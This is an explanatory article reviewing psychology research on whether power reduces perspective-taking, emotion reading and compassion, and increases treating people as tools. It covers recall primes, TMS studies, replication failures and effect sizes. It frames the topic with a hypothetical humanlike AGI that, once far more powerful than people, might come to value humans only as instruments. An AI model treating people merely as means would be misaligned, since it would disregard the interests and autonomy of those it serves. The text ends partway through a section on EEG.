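# Social power, perspective-taking and the treatment of people as tools, in humans and in humanlike AGI

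## What power, perspective-taking and objectification mean

Social power is asymmetric control over resources or outcomes that another person values. A manager who sets a clerk's pay has it, and so does a landlord in a town with few flats. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether holding power makes people worse at seeing the viewpoints and reading the feelings of those with less power, and more likely to value them mainly for their usefulness. Some researchers think power has all these effects. Others think the best-known findings are unreliable, or that power mostly frees people to pursue goals they already had.

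A version of the question applies to machines. Suppose engineers built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do roughly whatever people can, and gave it something like human social instincts. Would it come to see humans as tools once it was far more capable than they are and no longer needed them?

### Power, status, dominance and feeling powerful

Most psychologists treat power as a property of a relationship. Pratto (2020) explains that one party has power over another when the other needs things from it and cannot get them elsewhere. If two people depend on each other equally, both have power, but neither has more than the other. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on A, and Magee and Smith, in *The social distance theory of power*, equate power with asymmetric dependence. So a boss may have little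 power over an irreplaceable engineer, despite outranking her.

Galinsky, Magee and colleagues point out in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* that control over others usually brings independence from them. Powerful people can influence others and are also harder to influence. Control and independence can matter separately, because someone whose results depend on another person's actions (psychologists call this outcome dependence) has a practical reason to pay attention to that person.

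Not everyone accepts the resource definition. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically. People behave differently when a uniformed police officer walks into a bar, even though the officer has handed out no reward or punishment. This is a fair point about ordinary life, but control over resources is easier to build into an experiment and remains the prevalent definition.

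Status is respect and admiration that others grant, and a person can have a great deal of it without power (a retired judge, say). Some evidence supports the distinction. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more justly and power with treating them less justly. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, uses "dominance" for behaviour aimed at gaining power, often through assertive and confident action, so a dominant person may still have little power. Feeling powerful is a state of mind that can arise without control over anybody.

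### Understanding people, caring about them and using them

Saying that a boss "loses touch" with the staff can mean several different things. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Empathic accuracy is how correctly someone infers another person's feelings or thoughts. Both are about understanding, whereas concern means caring how the other person fares. Valuing someone only for their use is separate from all three.

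Suppose a warehouse supervisor needs someone to cover a Sunday shift, and one of her clerks has a sick child and is behind on the rent. She asks him because she sees that he is afraid of losing his job and will not refuse. She understands him very well but has no concern for him, and treats him only as a way to cover the shift. Her predecessor was fond of the clerk and took him off weekends as a kindness, not realizing that he needed the overtime. Her successor values the clerk only for his work, but she pays close attention to his feelings and asks about his child every morning because worried clerks mislabel boxes.

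The first supervisor would get full marks on a test of naming the emotion on a face, and a low score would not show that someone cares less.

### Treating people as means

The idea that there is something wrong with using people owes most to Immanuel Kant, whose Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because people can use each other without doing anything wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner, and neither wrongs the other.

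Philosophers disagree about where ordinary use turns into mere use. In Kant's example, a man borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep, so the lender cannot agree to what is really going on. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, takes this as a rule about the user's reasoning, on which I may use you only if I make my use of you conditional, as a matter of principle, on your genuine consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who picks prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner happens to consent because he thinks the results will help humanity, but the dictator would have gone ahead anyway. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses everyone except him merely as a means. Kleingeld's reading suits the subject of power rather well, because power often lets a person act whether or not others consent.

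Using someone also differs from pushing them aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an usher who shoves a spectator out of the way to reach a falling child. On one account, she has treated the spectator as an obstacle but has not used the spectator, whose presence contributes nothing to her aim. Someone who had no use for other people could still treat them as obstacles.

Objectification means treating a person as a thing. In *Objectification*, Nussbaum (1995) distinguishes seven ways of doing this. In *Human "Resources"?*, Belmi and Schroeder (2020) adapt her list to the workplace.

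| Nussbaum's feature | How the objectifier treats the person | An example at work, from Belmi and Schroeder |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | As a tool | Talking to a coworker only to get a resource they hold |
| Denial of autonomy | As unable to decide for themselves | Picking employees' retirement plans for them |
| Inertness | As lacking agency | Doubting that a coworker can do their share competently |
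| Fungibility | As interchangeable with other people or things | Swapping one employee for a similar one |
| Violability | As something one may break or break into | Failing to give workers meals and breaks |
| Ownership | As something to buy or sell | Forced child labour |
| Denial of subjectivity | As having no feelings worth considering | Forgetting that a coworker gets hungry, and expecting work through lunch |

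The philosopher Rae Langton later added reduction to body, reduction to appearance and silencing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*. Nussbaum treats objectification as a loose cluster of features. People sometimes apply the word when only one is present, though usually several appear together. A thing can also have one feature without another. For example, a word processor is a good tool because it is not inert, and a Monet painting can be owned even though nothing can substitute for it.

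Most writers put instrumentality at the centre of objectification, partly because of Kant's influence. Nussbaum also argues for its importance, using slavery as her example. Treating a slave as a tool does not logically require an owner to ignore the slave's pain, and some owners may consider it in a limited way. But once an owner sees a person as a tool, he very easily stops asking what that person feels or wants, and he struggles to say why a beating would be wrong except that it damages the tool. Instrumental treatment tends to lead to the other forms of objectification, though it does not entail them. This is a psychological claim as well as an ethical one, so evidence can count for or against it. Nussbaum does not think all instrumental treatment is bad. For example, she thinks it is fine to use a lover's stomach as a pillow if he would not mind, it does not hurt him, and you generally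 treat him as more than a pillow.

Some scholars disagree. *Understanding Objectification* (2012) argues that instrumental treatment is no more morally suspect than the other items on the list. *On the Nature of Objectification* counts any treatment of a person as a means to a goal as objectification. It concludes that objectification is inevitable, and that its morality depends on the goal and on whether the person wants to serve it. By that definition, hiring a willing and well-paid bricklayer is objectification, which is a very broad use of the word. The narrower sense, treating a person above all as a tool for one's own goals, is the one that makes people uneasy about powerful bosses.

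Dehumanization means attributing fewer human qualities to a person or group. Someone can dehumanize a distant people by seeing them as primitive or unfeeling, yet have no use for them. In *How objectifiers are granted power in the workplace*, Zhang, Wisse and Lord say objectification differs from dehumanization because it includes instrumentality, or treating people as tools. Their example of objectification is the "996" schedule, nine in the morning to nine at night for six days a week, under which employers value the staff who can keep it up and call the rest slackers. They add that objectifiers also deny their targets the capacity to plan and to feel. Nussbaum would not go that far, and a supervisor can use an employee as a tool and still ask after her sick child, which suggests that Nussbaum is right.

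### How researchers create power and measure its effects

Comparing real managers with real subordinates does not isolate the effect of power, because people who want power may differ from people who do not. A callous manager may have been callous before the promotion. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random, which they do in several ways.

The most common method is the power prime, a short task meant to make someone feel powerful or powerless. In the recall version, some participants write about "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals", while others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about what they did yesterday. Some primes are subtler. Galinsky and colleagues gave people word fragments that they could complete only with words such as "boss" and "authority", while a comparison group completed words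 such as "envelope".

A second method assigns participants roles that may give them some real power. Guinote describes an experiment in which Fiske and Dépret asked participants to assess internship applicants. They told some participants that their views would count for 30 percent of the decision and others that their views would count for nothing. In other studies, one participant plays the manager and another the subordinate, and the manager's evaluation determines the subordinate's pay.

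Experimenters can also give participants control over money or goods. In the dictator game, from economics, one player divides a sum between themselves and a partner who has no say. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, put people in groups of seven, in which one allocator distributed lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. The allocator could not keep any tickets and earned the same fixed fee as the observer, so the two differed in power but not in pay. Giving people real or role-based control in this way is called structural manipulation.

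Guinote thinks the various manipulations generally have similar effects, but Khademi and colleagues are less sure. Writing an essay about power gives participants a strong hint about the topic, and they may then act as they think powerful people should, which psychologists call a demand effect. In a study of 1,632 people by Khademi and colleagues, participants who did the recall task were more likely to work out the hypothesis than those who handed out tickets. This matters because primes are common, making up 54 percent of the manipulations in a review of 399 experiments that they cite.

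A study's comparison group also affects what it can show about power. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, sorted 399 studies by design and found that 64.4 percent compared high power with low power without a neutral group, while only 17 percent had all three groups. If powerful people do worse than powerless people in a study without a neutral group, the study can't show whether high power worsened performance or low power improved it.

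The outcomes measured vary as much as the manipulations. Some researchers set tasks with a right answer, such as reading an emotion from a face or allowing for what another person does not know, as Galinsky's experiments on perspective-taking do. Neuroscientists record motor resonance, the activity in an observer's motor system while watching someone else act. Others ask participants whom they would like to work with or what they would do in an imagined situation, or give them real money to divide. Answers about imagined situations have no consequences for participants, so they are the easiest to adjust to what the experimenter seems to want.

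### Reading the numbers

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around their average. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one of Galinsky and colleagues' experiments, 52 students invented product names. Those who had completed the power words produced an average of 2.70 names that did not copy the examples they were given, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Given the spread in the two groups, d is about 0.57.

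A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Over many studies, 95 percent intervals will contain the true value 95 times in 100. For the product names, the interval runs from just above zero to about 1.1, which is very wide, as intervals from samples of this size usually are.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 40 of 100 powerful people misjudge something and 25 of 100 others do, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, and the odds ratio is 2. The powerful people are 1.6 times as likely to make the mistake (40 percent against 25 percent), not twice as likely. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

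Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. The average of the published results then exaggerates the true effect, and can show an effect where none exists.

### What a humanlike AGI would be

A humanlike AGI is a hypothetical general AI whose motivations are based on, or closely resemble, human social instincts, the drives behind compassion, guilt and the desire for approval. A chatbot that writes like a person doesn't necessarily qualify, because the definition is about motivations. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the related term "brain-like AGI" for a system that learns and makes decisions by the same broad methods as the human brain. Such a system might not be humanlike, because engineers could copy the brain's way of learning and leave out the social drives.

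By Emerson's definition, an AGI that ran its own power stations and factories could have more power than any person has ever had. It might control nearly everything people need while needing nothing from them, whereas even a dictator depends on soldiers and farmers. A student with a 30 percent say in who gets an internship has far less power than such an AGI could have.

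## The view that power weakens perspective-taking and emotion reading

In most workplaces, the staff know much more about the boss than she knows about each of them. They know which mornings to leave her alone and can tell from her face when she is about to say no. Some psychologists think power itself causes much of this imbalance. On their view, even a considerate clerk who became a supervisor would get worse at working out what her old colleagues see, know and feel.

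These psychologists see some good in power. In Live Science's *Your Boss Really is Clueless*, Adam Galinsky, the social psychologist behind the best-known experiments, says that power helps people act, but sometimes in misguided ways because they have ignored other perspectives. He compares it to "having a gas pedal without a good steering wheel". Galinsky told Snibbe (2007), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that people feel betrayed when a boss ignores their views, and then get angry or seek revenge, which can weaken the boss's power.

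### Fiske's explanation: attention follows dependence

Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, set out to explain why powerful people stereotype, or judge individuals by their beliefs about the group. She argues that people who lack power want to predict, and if possible influence, whoever controls what happens to them. For example, a clerk whose supervisor sets his shifts needs to know how she responds when somebody asks for a Friday off, and a general belief that supervisors are strict is little help. So he watches her closely, and his picture of her becomes too detailed for a stereotype to fit.

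The supervisor has less reason to watch him, because her own results don't depend much on any one clerk. She also has less attention to spare. Restating Fiske's argument, Overbeck and Park (2001) say that a boss probably has many employees, while each employee probably has only one boss. If she has fifteen clerks and spends an hour a week thinking about them, each gets four minutes, while any of them could spend the whole hour on her. Stereotypes give her a quicker way to judge them.

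Fiske adds that powerful people with a strong need for dominance may not want to pay attention to their subordinates. Overbeck and Park mention that such people may also be drawn to powerful jobs. If so, this part of the argument is partly about who gets power, and choosing supervisors at random would remove that selection effect. The points about need and spare attention would still apply.

Fiske also thinks that stereotyping and power reinforce each other, because stereotyping is a way of controlling people and justifies leaving things as they are. For example, a supervisor who assumes that older clerks can't learn the new software will not train them, so they stay in jobs where she has no need to know them better.

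Fiske's explanation is attractive because it assumes only that powerful people are busy and can get by without information about their subordinates, not that they are selfish or bad at understanding people. It also suggests when the problem should go away. If a supervisor's bonus depends on the work of one of her two clerks, we would expect her to study that clerk carefully. A boss who barely notices her clerks may also be excellent at reading the directors above her.

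### Approach and inhibition

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a broader explanation, the approach-inhibition theory of power. They drew on the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's idea that people have two motivational systems: an approach system that moves them towards rewards, and an inhibition system that makes them stop and check when they face threats or punishments.

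Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* summarizes how Keltner and his co-authors use these systems to explain the effects of power. Powerful people have access to more rewards, and fewer people can punish or restrain them, so their approach system is more active. They feel better, notice rewards, make quick and automatic judgements, and act on their own inclinations. People with little power face more threats and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. They feel worse, look out for danger, think more slowly and systematically, and adjust their behaviour to the people around them.

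This could affect perspective-taking because a person's own view of a situation comes to mind first and without effort, while allowing for someone else's view takes an extra step. Someone who is thinking quickly and feels no threat is more likely to skip that step than someone who is worried about making a mistake in front of the boss. If this is right, people with little power may be better at seeing other viewpoints because they are anxious, not because they are kinder.

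Keltner and his co-authors laid out 12 propositions and 29 hypotheses, and drew on a wide range of evidence. Powerful people take second helpings more readily, eat more messily and interrupt more. US Supreme Court justices wrote more complex arguments when they belonged to a minority than when they wrote for a unanimous court. The Supreme Court example is not very strong, because unanimous cases may be easier, and a dissenting justice has an opposing argument to answer.

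Experiments give better support to the part of the theory about action. In *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), people who had held power during a group exercise were readier to ask for another card when they played simulated blackjack than people who had held none. In another experiment, participants who had done a high-power prime were more likely to do something about a fan that was annoying them as they worked. But neither result shows that power weakens people's understanding of others, since someone can be readier to act and still understand others well.

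According to the theory, power should have weaker effects on people who must answer for their decisions or whose position is under threat. For example, a head teacher who must explain each expulsion to a board of parents has a reason to take more time over the decision. The theory also allows for differences between individuals and between cultures.

The two explanations differ in how well they apply to the power prime. A student who spends a few minutes writing about a time when she had power gains no subordinates, and her results depend on other people as much as before, so most of Fiske's reasons don't apply to her. The approach-inhibition theory can apply if remembering power brings back the mood and habits of thought that go with it. Galinsky thinks it does. He told Live Science that in past studies such recollections had exactly the same effects as actually putting people in positions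 of power. Much of the evidence on perspective-taking depends on something like this strong claim being true.

### Experiments on seeing, knowing and reading faces

The central evidence comes from Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, who ran four experiments and a correlational study.

In the first experiment, 57 students did a recall prime for either high or low power, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A person can draw the letter as if reading it from inside their own head, which makes it backwards to anyone facing them, or draw it so that another person can read it. The task tests whether people take another person's visual perspective without a reminder, not whether they are able to, since everyone knows that other people see a forehead from the front.

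In the high-power group, 8 of the 24 students (33 percent) drew the self-oriented E, and the other 16 drew the letter for other people to read. In the low-power group, 4 of 33 (12 percent) drew the self-oriented E. The odds ratio is about 3.6, but with so few students the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 14, so the data are compatible with a very large effect and, just barely, with none. Demand effects are unlikely, because few students would guess that drawing on their foreheads was related to the essay they had just written.

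The next two experiments tested whether participants could set aside something that they knew and another person did not. Participants imagined a bad dinner at a restaurant that a colleague had recommended, after which somebody sent the colleague an e-mail praising the place. Anyone who had been at the dinner would know that the praise was sarcastic, but the colleague had not been there and had no way to know. Participants judged how the colleague would take the message.

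Among 42 participants, those in the high-power group were more inclined than the low-power group to think the colleague would notice the sarcasm (d = 0.77). The average high-power participant gave a more self-centred answer than about 78 percent of the low-power group. In a reversed version of the task, with 51 participants, the high-power group again put too much weight on their private knowledge (d = 0.68), which makes it less likely that the first result arose just because powerful people are quicker to see sarcasm everywhere. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence intervals run from roughly 0.1 to 1.4 for the original version and from 0.1 to 1.2 for the reversed one. Both exclude zero, but they are too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

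*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* explains these results in terms of anchoring. People start from their own vantage point and adjust towards the other person's, but powerful people do not adjust far enough. This fits the approach-inhibition theory quite well, since adjusting is the slow, careful part of the process.

The last experiment tested emotion reading. Students looked at photographs of faces showing happiness, sadness, fear or anger, and said which emotion each one showed. Those who had recalled having power made 4.54 errors on average, nearly 50% more than the control group's 3.11. This is a simple test of empathic accuracy, since the students saw only a still face, with no voice or context.

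The face experiment was also the only one with a neutral control group. Both Fiske and the approach-inhibition theorists expect people *without* power to be unusually attentive, which alone could explain the results of the letter and e-mail experiments. So, of these experiments, only the one with faces can support the claim that power makes people worse than they would otherwise be.

In the correlational study of 32 participants, those who scored higher on a measure of power scored lower on a measure of perspective-taking. Because the study used no prime, it is a useful check on the experiments, but it can't show whether power affects perspective-taking or the other way round. The sample was also very small for this kind of study, so a correlation weaker than about 0.35 in either direction would not have reached statistical significance.

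The main strength of these studies is their variety. Power went with poorer performance at judging what other people see, know and feel, and chance would not often produce that pattern in unbiased research. But each study was small, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the larger Many Labs 3 project tried to reproduce the effect of power on perspective-taking and failed.

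### Hearing about another person's suffering

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied people listening to a stranger describe a painful experience, which is very different from naming the emotion in a photograph. They put 118 undergraduates into same-sex pairs of strangers, who sat about two feet apart. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about an event from the past five years that had caused them a great deal of emotional pain. About 30 percent of the conversations were about death or serious illness, and many of the others were about break-ups or family conflict.

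This study measured how powerful students generally felt and didn't give any of them power. Beforehand, they rated statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" from 1 to 7, and their average score was 5.19. A student one standard deviation below the average would have scored 4.26, still slightly above the midpoint. The "low-power" listeners were therefore mostly people who felt moderately powerful, so the results provide little evidence about people who feel helpless.

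After each conversation, both people rated their own distress, and the listener also rated their own compassion. Among low-power listeners, distress rose by 0.36 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the talker's distress. Among high-power listeners, it hardly changed (a slope of -0.02). Compassion also rose with the talker's distress among low-power listeners (a slope of 0.31), but among high-power listeners the slope of -0.19 was not significantly different from zero. Independent coders judged that high-power listeners had heard more intense stories, so weaker stories do not explain the difference.

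Van Kleef and colleagues also used electrodes on the listeners' torsos to measure respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the rise and fall of the heart rate with breathing, which tends to increase when people calm themselves. It increased with the talker's distress in high-power listeners but not in low-power ones. They tentatively suggest that powerful listeners were protecting themselves against the other person's pain.

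The study found no clear sign that high-power listeners were worse at judging how distressed their partners were. The correlation between the talker's own rating and the listener's guess was 0.22 for high-power listeners and 0.24 for low-power listeners, so both groups judged distress rather poorly. A more sensitive test found somewhat lower accuracy among high-power listeners, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a small deficit remains possible. Still, a difference in accuracy does not seem to explain the large differences in feeling.

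This result counts against the view that powerful people lack compassion because they can't see that others are suffering. Van Kleef and colleagues themselves conclude that powerful people do not necessarily pay less attention to others, but seem less motivated to respond. The supervisor who asked her clerk to work Sunday because she knew he was afraid also understood his feelings without being concerned about them.

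Their evidence about motivation is suggestive. High-power listeners had less wish to befriend their partners, and talkers felt less connected to them. Once the analysis controlled for the wish for friendship, the link between the talker's distress and the low-power listener's feelings disappeared. Perhaps the less powerful students were moved partly because they hoped to make a friend. But the students answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so the lack of feeling may have come first. A listener who felt nothing during a stranger's story would have less interest in seeing that stranger again.

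Because the study did not assign power at random, some other trait could also be responsible. For example, high-power students began in a better mood. The results held after adjusting for initial mood, but Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have kept their distance to protect their good mood. They may also have already had plenty of friends. This second possibility does not really compete with the dependence explanation, since students with plenty of friends would have less need for a new one.

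Van Kleef and colleagues also cite 2004 experiments in which negotiators with little power conceded more to angry opponents than to happy ones, while powerful negotiators did not adjust their demands to the opponent's mood. The powerful negotiators probably noticed the anger but had no reason to worry about it, although they may have missed it.

### Social class

If power weakens attention to others by making people less dependent on them, money should have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Upper-Class People Have Trouble Recognizing Others' Emotions* gives the example of parents who can't pay for daycare. Unlike parents who can, they have to rely on favours from neighbours and relatives, so it helps them to be able to tell when those people are getting tired of helping.

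Kraus, Côté and Keltner (2010), in *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy*, tested the idea in three studies. In the first, university employees (200 of them, according to DailyGood's *You Can't Buy Empathy*) identified the emotions in photographs of faces, and those with less education did better. In the second, students took part in a group job interview with a stranger, and those who placed their families higher on the social scale were less accurate about what the stranger was feeling. The second test was more lifelike because the emotions were real and the person was in the room.

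In the final study, an experiment, Kraus and his co-authors led some people to feel that they were of a lower class than they actually were, and those people became better at reading emotions from pictures of the muscles around the eyes. The result is important because education and family background are correlated with many other things, such as age and type of work, and briefly changing how people feel about their rank doesn't change any of those. Kraus concluded that the difference is "not something ingrained in the individual".

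The three researchers also proposed a more specific mechanism. People from lower classes more often explain events by outside circumstances. When a colleague snaps at them, they are more likely to think of a deadline or a sick child and less likely to think the colleague is rude. This habit statistically accounted for the link between class and accuracy. The mechanism is compatible with Fiske's explanation but adds that accuracy depends on how people interpret behaviour as well as how long they look at it.

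It is unclear how far these results hold beyond the original samples. In *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?*, Deveney, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied more than 10,000 people in total. Their first sample, of 179, gave partial support. People who saw themselves as higher class were slightly worse at identifying emotions (a standardized slope of -0.15), as were people with more education, but the other objective measure of class did not show this pattern. The much larger online samples that followed did not reproduce the pattern. Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy*, found the reverse across several cultures. Because the evidence is so divided, research on class only weakly supports a general claim about power.

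Class is also an imperfect stand-in for power. A wealthy widow who lives alone may depend on nobody and control nobody, while a prison guard on a low wage has a lot of power over the prisoners in his wing. If the guard reads faces well, that could be because his background taught him to or because missing a sign of trouble in his job is dangerous.

### Why respect may have the opposite effect

Promotion usually brings both status (respect) and power (control). In *Looking Out From the Top*, Blader, Shirako and Chen (2016) argue that earlier researchers focused on power and neglected status. They predicted that high status would improve perspective-taking, even though high power generally reduces it. In five studies using various methods and covering several forms of perspective-taking, they found that status and power had different effects, as predicted.

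People with status have to keep track of what others think, because others grant status and can take it back. An admired village doctor will lose that admiration if she stops listening to her patients, but a landlord can keep collecting rent from tenants who despise him as long as they have nowhere else to live. This difference between status and power fits Fiske's idea that people pay attention to those they depend on. It fits the approach-inhibition theory less well, because respect is also a reward and should put people in a good mood. Supporters of that theory might add that the fear of losing respect keeps a person careful.

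Some evidence on status conflicts with this. PsyPost's *Individuals perceiving their social status as higher* describes a study in which people who rated their own status as higher tended to be worse at perceiving emotions in pictures. But someone can rate their standing in society highly without having earned the respect of anyone they deal with. The study's tasks also used photographs, so participants didn't risk losing anyone's good opinion.

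If Blader and colleagues are right, comparing managers with their staff is a poor way to measure the effects of power. When a new manager gains control over her team and also wins its respect, the control gives her a reason to pay less attention to its members, while the respect gives her a reason to pay more. She might understand them about as well as before, even though power and status had both affected her.

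## Brain studies of how the powerful respond to other people

People can misjudge their own feelings, and their effort on emotion-reading tests can vary, so some researchers have measured brain activity while one person watches another. In the best-known work, the neuroscientist Sukhvinder Obhi and his colleagues found that people who had been thinking about having power showed a weaker motor response to the sight of a moving hand than people who had been thinking about lacking it.

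KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013) presents Obhi's view, that power changes how the brain operates, as an alternative to the idea that powerful people are too busy to attend to those beneath them, but both could be true. If a busy supervisor barely looks at her clerk, her brain will also respond less to him, and measuring that weaker response doesn't explain its cause.

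### How a twitch reveals motor resonance

The motor resonance people show while watching someone else move is usually too weak to move a muscle, so researchers detect it with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). They hold a wire coil against the scalp, above the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and send a brief magnetic pulse. The pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and electrodes on the skin measure the twitch. If watching the other person has made the motor cortex more excitable, the same pulse produces a larger twitch.

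In *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, Farwaha and Obhi (2019) put electrodes over a muscle at the base of the right thumb and lowered the strength of the pulse until it was just enough to produce a visible twitch more than half the time. Each participant then received 30 pulses while looking at a cross on a screen and 30 while watching a hand squeeze a rubber ball between thumb and finger. The score was the percentage change in average twitch size between the cross and the hand, so an increase from 1.0 to 1.2 millivolts would score 20 percent.

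Loporto, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms*, found motor resonance only with weak pulses. Strong pulses can directly stimulate the nerve fibres that run to the spinal cord, bypassing much of the brain activity that researchers want to measure.

Careful researchers also record from a muscle that the observed action doesn't use, because an exciting video might make the whole motor system more excitable, so that every muscle twitches more. Only a change specific to the muscle used in the action shows that the observer's brain is responding to that particular movement.

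### The ball-squeezing experiment

Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, used TMS to test how feeling powerful affects motor resonance. They randomly assigned participants to high-power, low-power or neutral versions of the recall prime. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*. The high-power group showed less motor resonance than the low-power group.

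Obhi came to the subject by studying mimicry, the way people unconsciously copy each other's posture and gestures. In a 2019 interview with Howard Kaplan, he said that people copy others less when they feel independent, and that his group had found the same pattern in the motor cortex. Other psychologists had found that powerful people rarely copy less powerful partners, while powerless people often copy powerful ones. The experiment tested whether power would have a similar effect on the motor cortex.

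Random assignment is one strength of the design. Another is that a participant who guesses the hypothesis would find it hard to make her thumb twitch less in response to a magnetic pulse. She could still pay less attention to the video, which might also reduce the twitch.

However, the participants had no power over the person whose hand they saw. They watched an anonymous hand do something dull after writing an essay about somebody else, which is quite different from a boss looking at a frightened employee. The result also depends on a recall prime, a method that has attracted serious doubts. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014) reported a call to repeat the experiment with more participants, but no laboratory seems to have published a direct replication.

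It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from having power rather than lacking it. Obhi told Kaplan that the powerful participants "weren't really mirroring" and that the motor cortex of the powerless ones was quite active. Lacking power may well matter more. In *Social power and frontal alpha asymmetry*, which used similar primes to study brain activity linked to readiness to act, the low-power group was the one that stood out. Obhi says people in the neutral group looked much like the powerful ones.

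The experiment also does not suggest that power permanently damages the brain. The prime was a short essay, and Obhi thinks a person's sense of power can change within minutes, as when a middle manager leaves a meeting with her boss and walks into one with her team. He calls the effects of power "default effects" and thinks people can resist them once they know about them. According to The Varsity, his co-author Michael Inzlicht believes that everyone has the mental apparatus for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. On that view, a powerful person with a weak response may be fully able to respond, and may do so when she has a reason to.

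### Leaders and followers on Instagram

Farwaha and Obhi extended the work to online status in 2019. They asked students to log in to Instagram and write down how many followers they had and how many accounts they followed. They classed students with more followers than accounts they followed as "leaders" and the rest as "followers". The experimenter did not see the answers until afterwards. Participants had to count the squeezes in the video, which should have kept their attention on the hand.

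The analysis included 27 of the 38 volunteers; most of the others were excluded because their twitches were unclear. While participants watched the hand, twitches grew by an average of 13.9 percent in the 14 followers and shrank by an average of 26.2 percent in the 13 leaders. The difference is large (d = 1.15), but the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.0.

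Samples this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 13 people in one group and 14 in the other, a difference below about 0.8 standard deviations could not have reached statistical significance. If the true effect were a medium one of 0.5, a study like this would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and would overestimate it whenever it did. Farwaha and Obhi based their sample size on earlier TMS studies, including the one by Hogeveen and colleagues, and assumed an effect of 1.19. That assumption is reasonable only if the earlier studies did not overestimate the effect.

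It is also unclear which group was responding unusually. The overall averages suggest that leaders' twitches reliably shrank, while the increase among followers could be chance. But when Farwaha and Obhi split each block in half and analysed the halves separately, they found a clear increase among followers and no reliable change among leaders. Followers' responses were higher than leaders' in both analyses.

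Farwaha and Obhi acknowledge several limits. They recorded from only one muscle, so they can't show that the response was specific to the observed movement. Like Hogeveen and colleagues, they took only one baseline, before the video, so a general drift in excitability during the session could have affected the results. They also did not measure participants' offline status. The highest ratio in the sample was 1.95 followers for every account followed, so the "leaders" were ordinary students. Having followers is also closer to status than to power, since nobody's pay or grades depend on the account they follow. Blader and his colleagues found that status and power had different effects on perspective-taking, so we may not learn much about bosses from a result about Instagram.

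### Whether people copy others less

If power weakens motor resonance, it might also make people less likely to copy what they see. However, in the thesis *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry*, Hogeveen (2010) found only a moderate correlation between resonance and mimicry and concluded that resonance alone may not be enough to produce mimicry.

*Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments that found no effect of status or power on copying. The last experiment is the most relevant because it used the same kind of recall prime as the ball-squeezing study and had 146 participants. People lifted their index finger when they saw a 1 and their middle finger when they saw a 2, while a hand on the screen sometimes lifted a finger too. Participants responded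 about 52 milliseconds faster when the hand lifted the same finger they had to lift, but this advantage was almost the same in the high-power and low-power groups.

Farmer and colleagues calculated that their data were about 6.6 times as likely if power had no effect as if it had one. This ratio depends on what sizes of effect they compared with no effect. Their calculation put half the weight on differences larger than one standard deviation, so it is good evidence against a huge effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

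The high-power group was slower overall, averaging 477 milliseconds against 446 for the low-power group and 424 for the neutral group. Farmer and colleagues suggest that participants who felt powerful were less attentive or less motivated. This could also affect the TMS results, because if an essay about power makes people a little bored with the next task, they may respond less to a squeezing hand even if they are just as sensitive to people as before.

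In contrast, the dissertation *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, from Obhi's university, McMaster, reports that people of higher class or with more power were less likely to copy certain social stimuli automatically, and that Instagram leaders copied less than followers. But Farwaha and Obhi (2021) found that the Instagram difference appeared only when people had been thinking about their status beforehand. The results may differ because of the movements participants watched. Farmer and colleagues used plain finger movements and acknowledge that gestures with more social meaning might produce an effect. The evidence that power reduces copying is mixed.

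### Social class and electrical activity in the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The mu rhythm, which appears over the motor cortex, weakens when people move and when they watch others move. Researchers call this mu suppression and often treat it as another sign of motor resonance.

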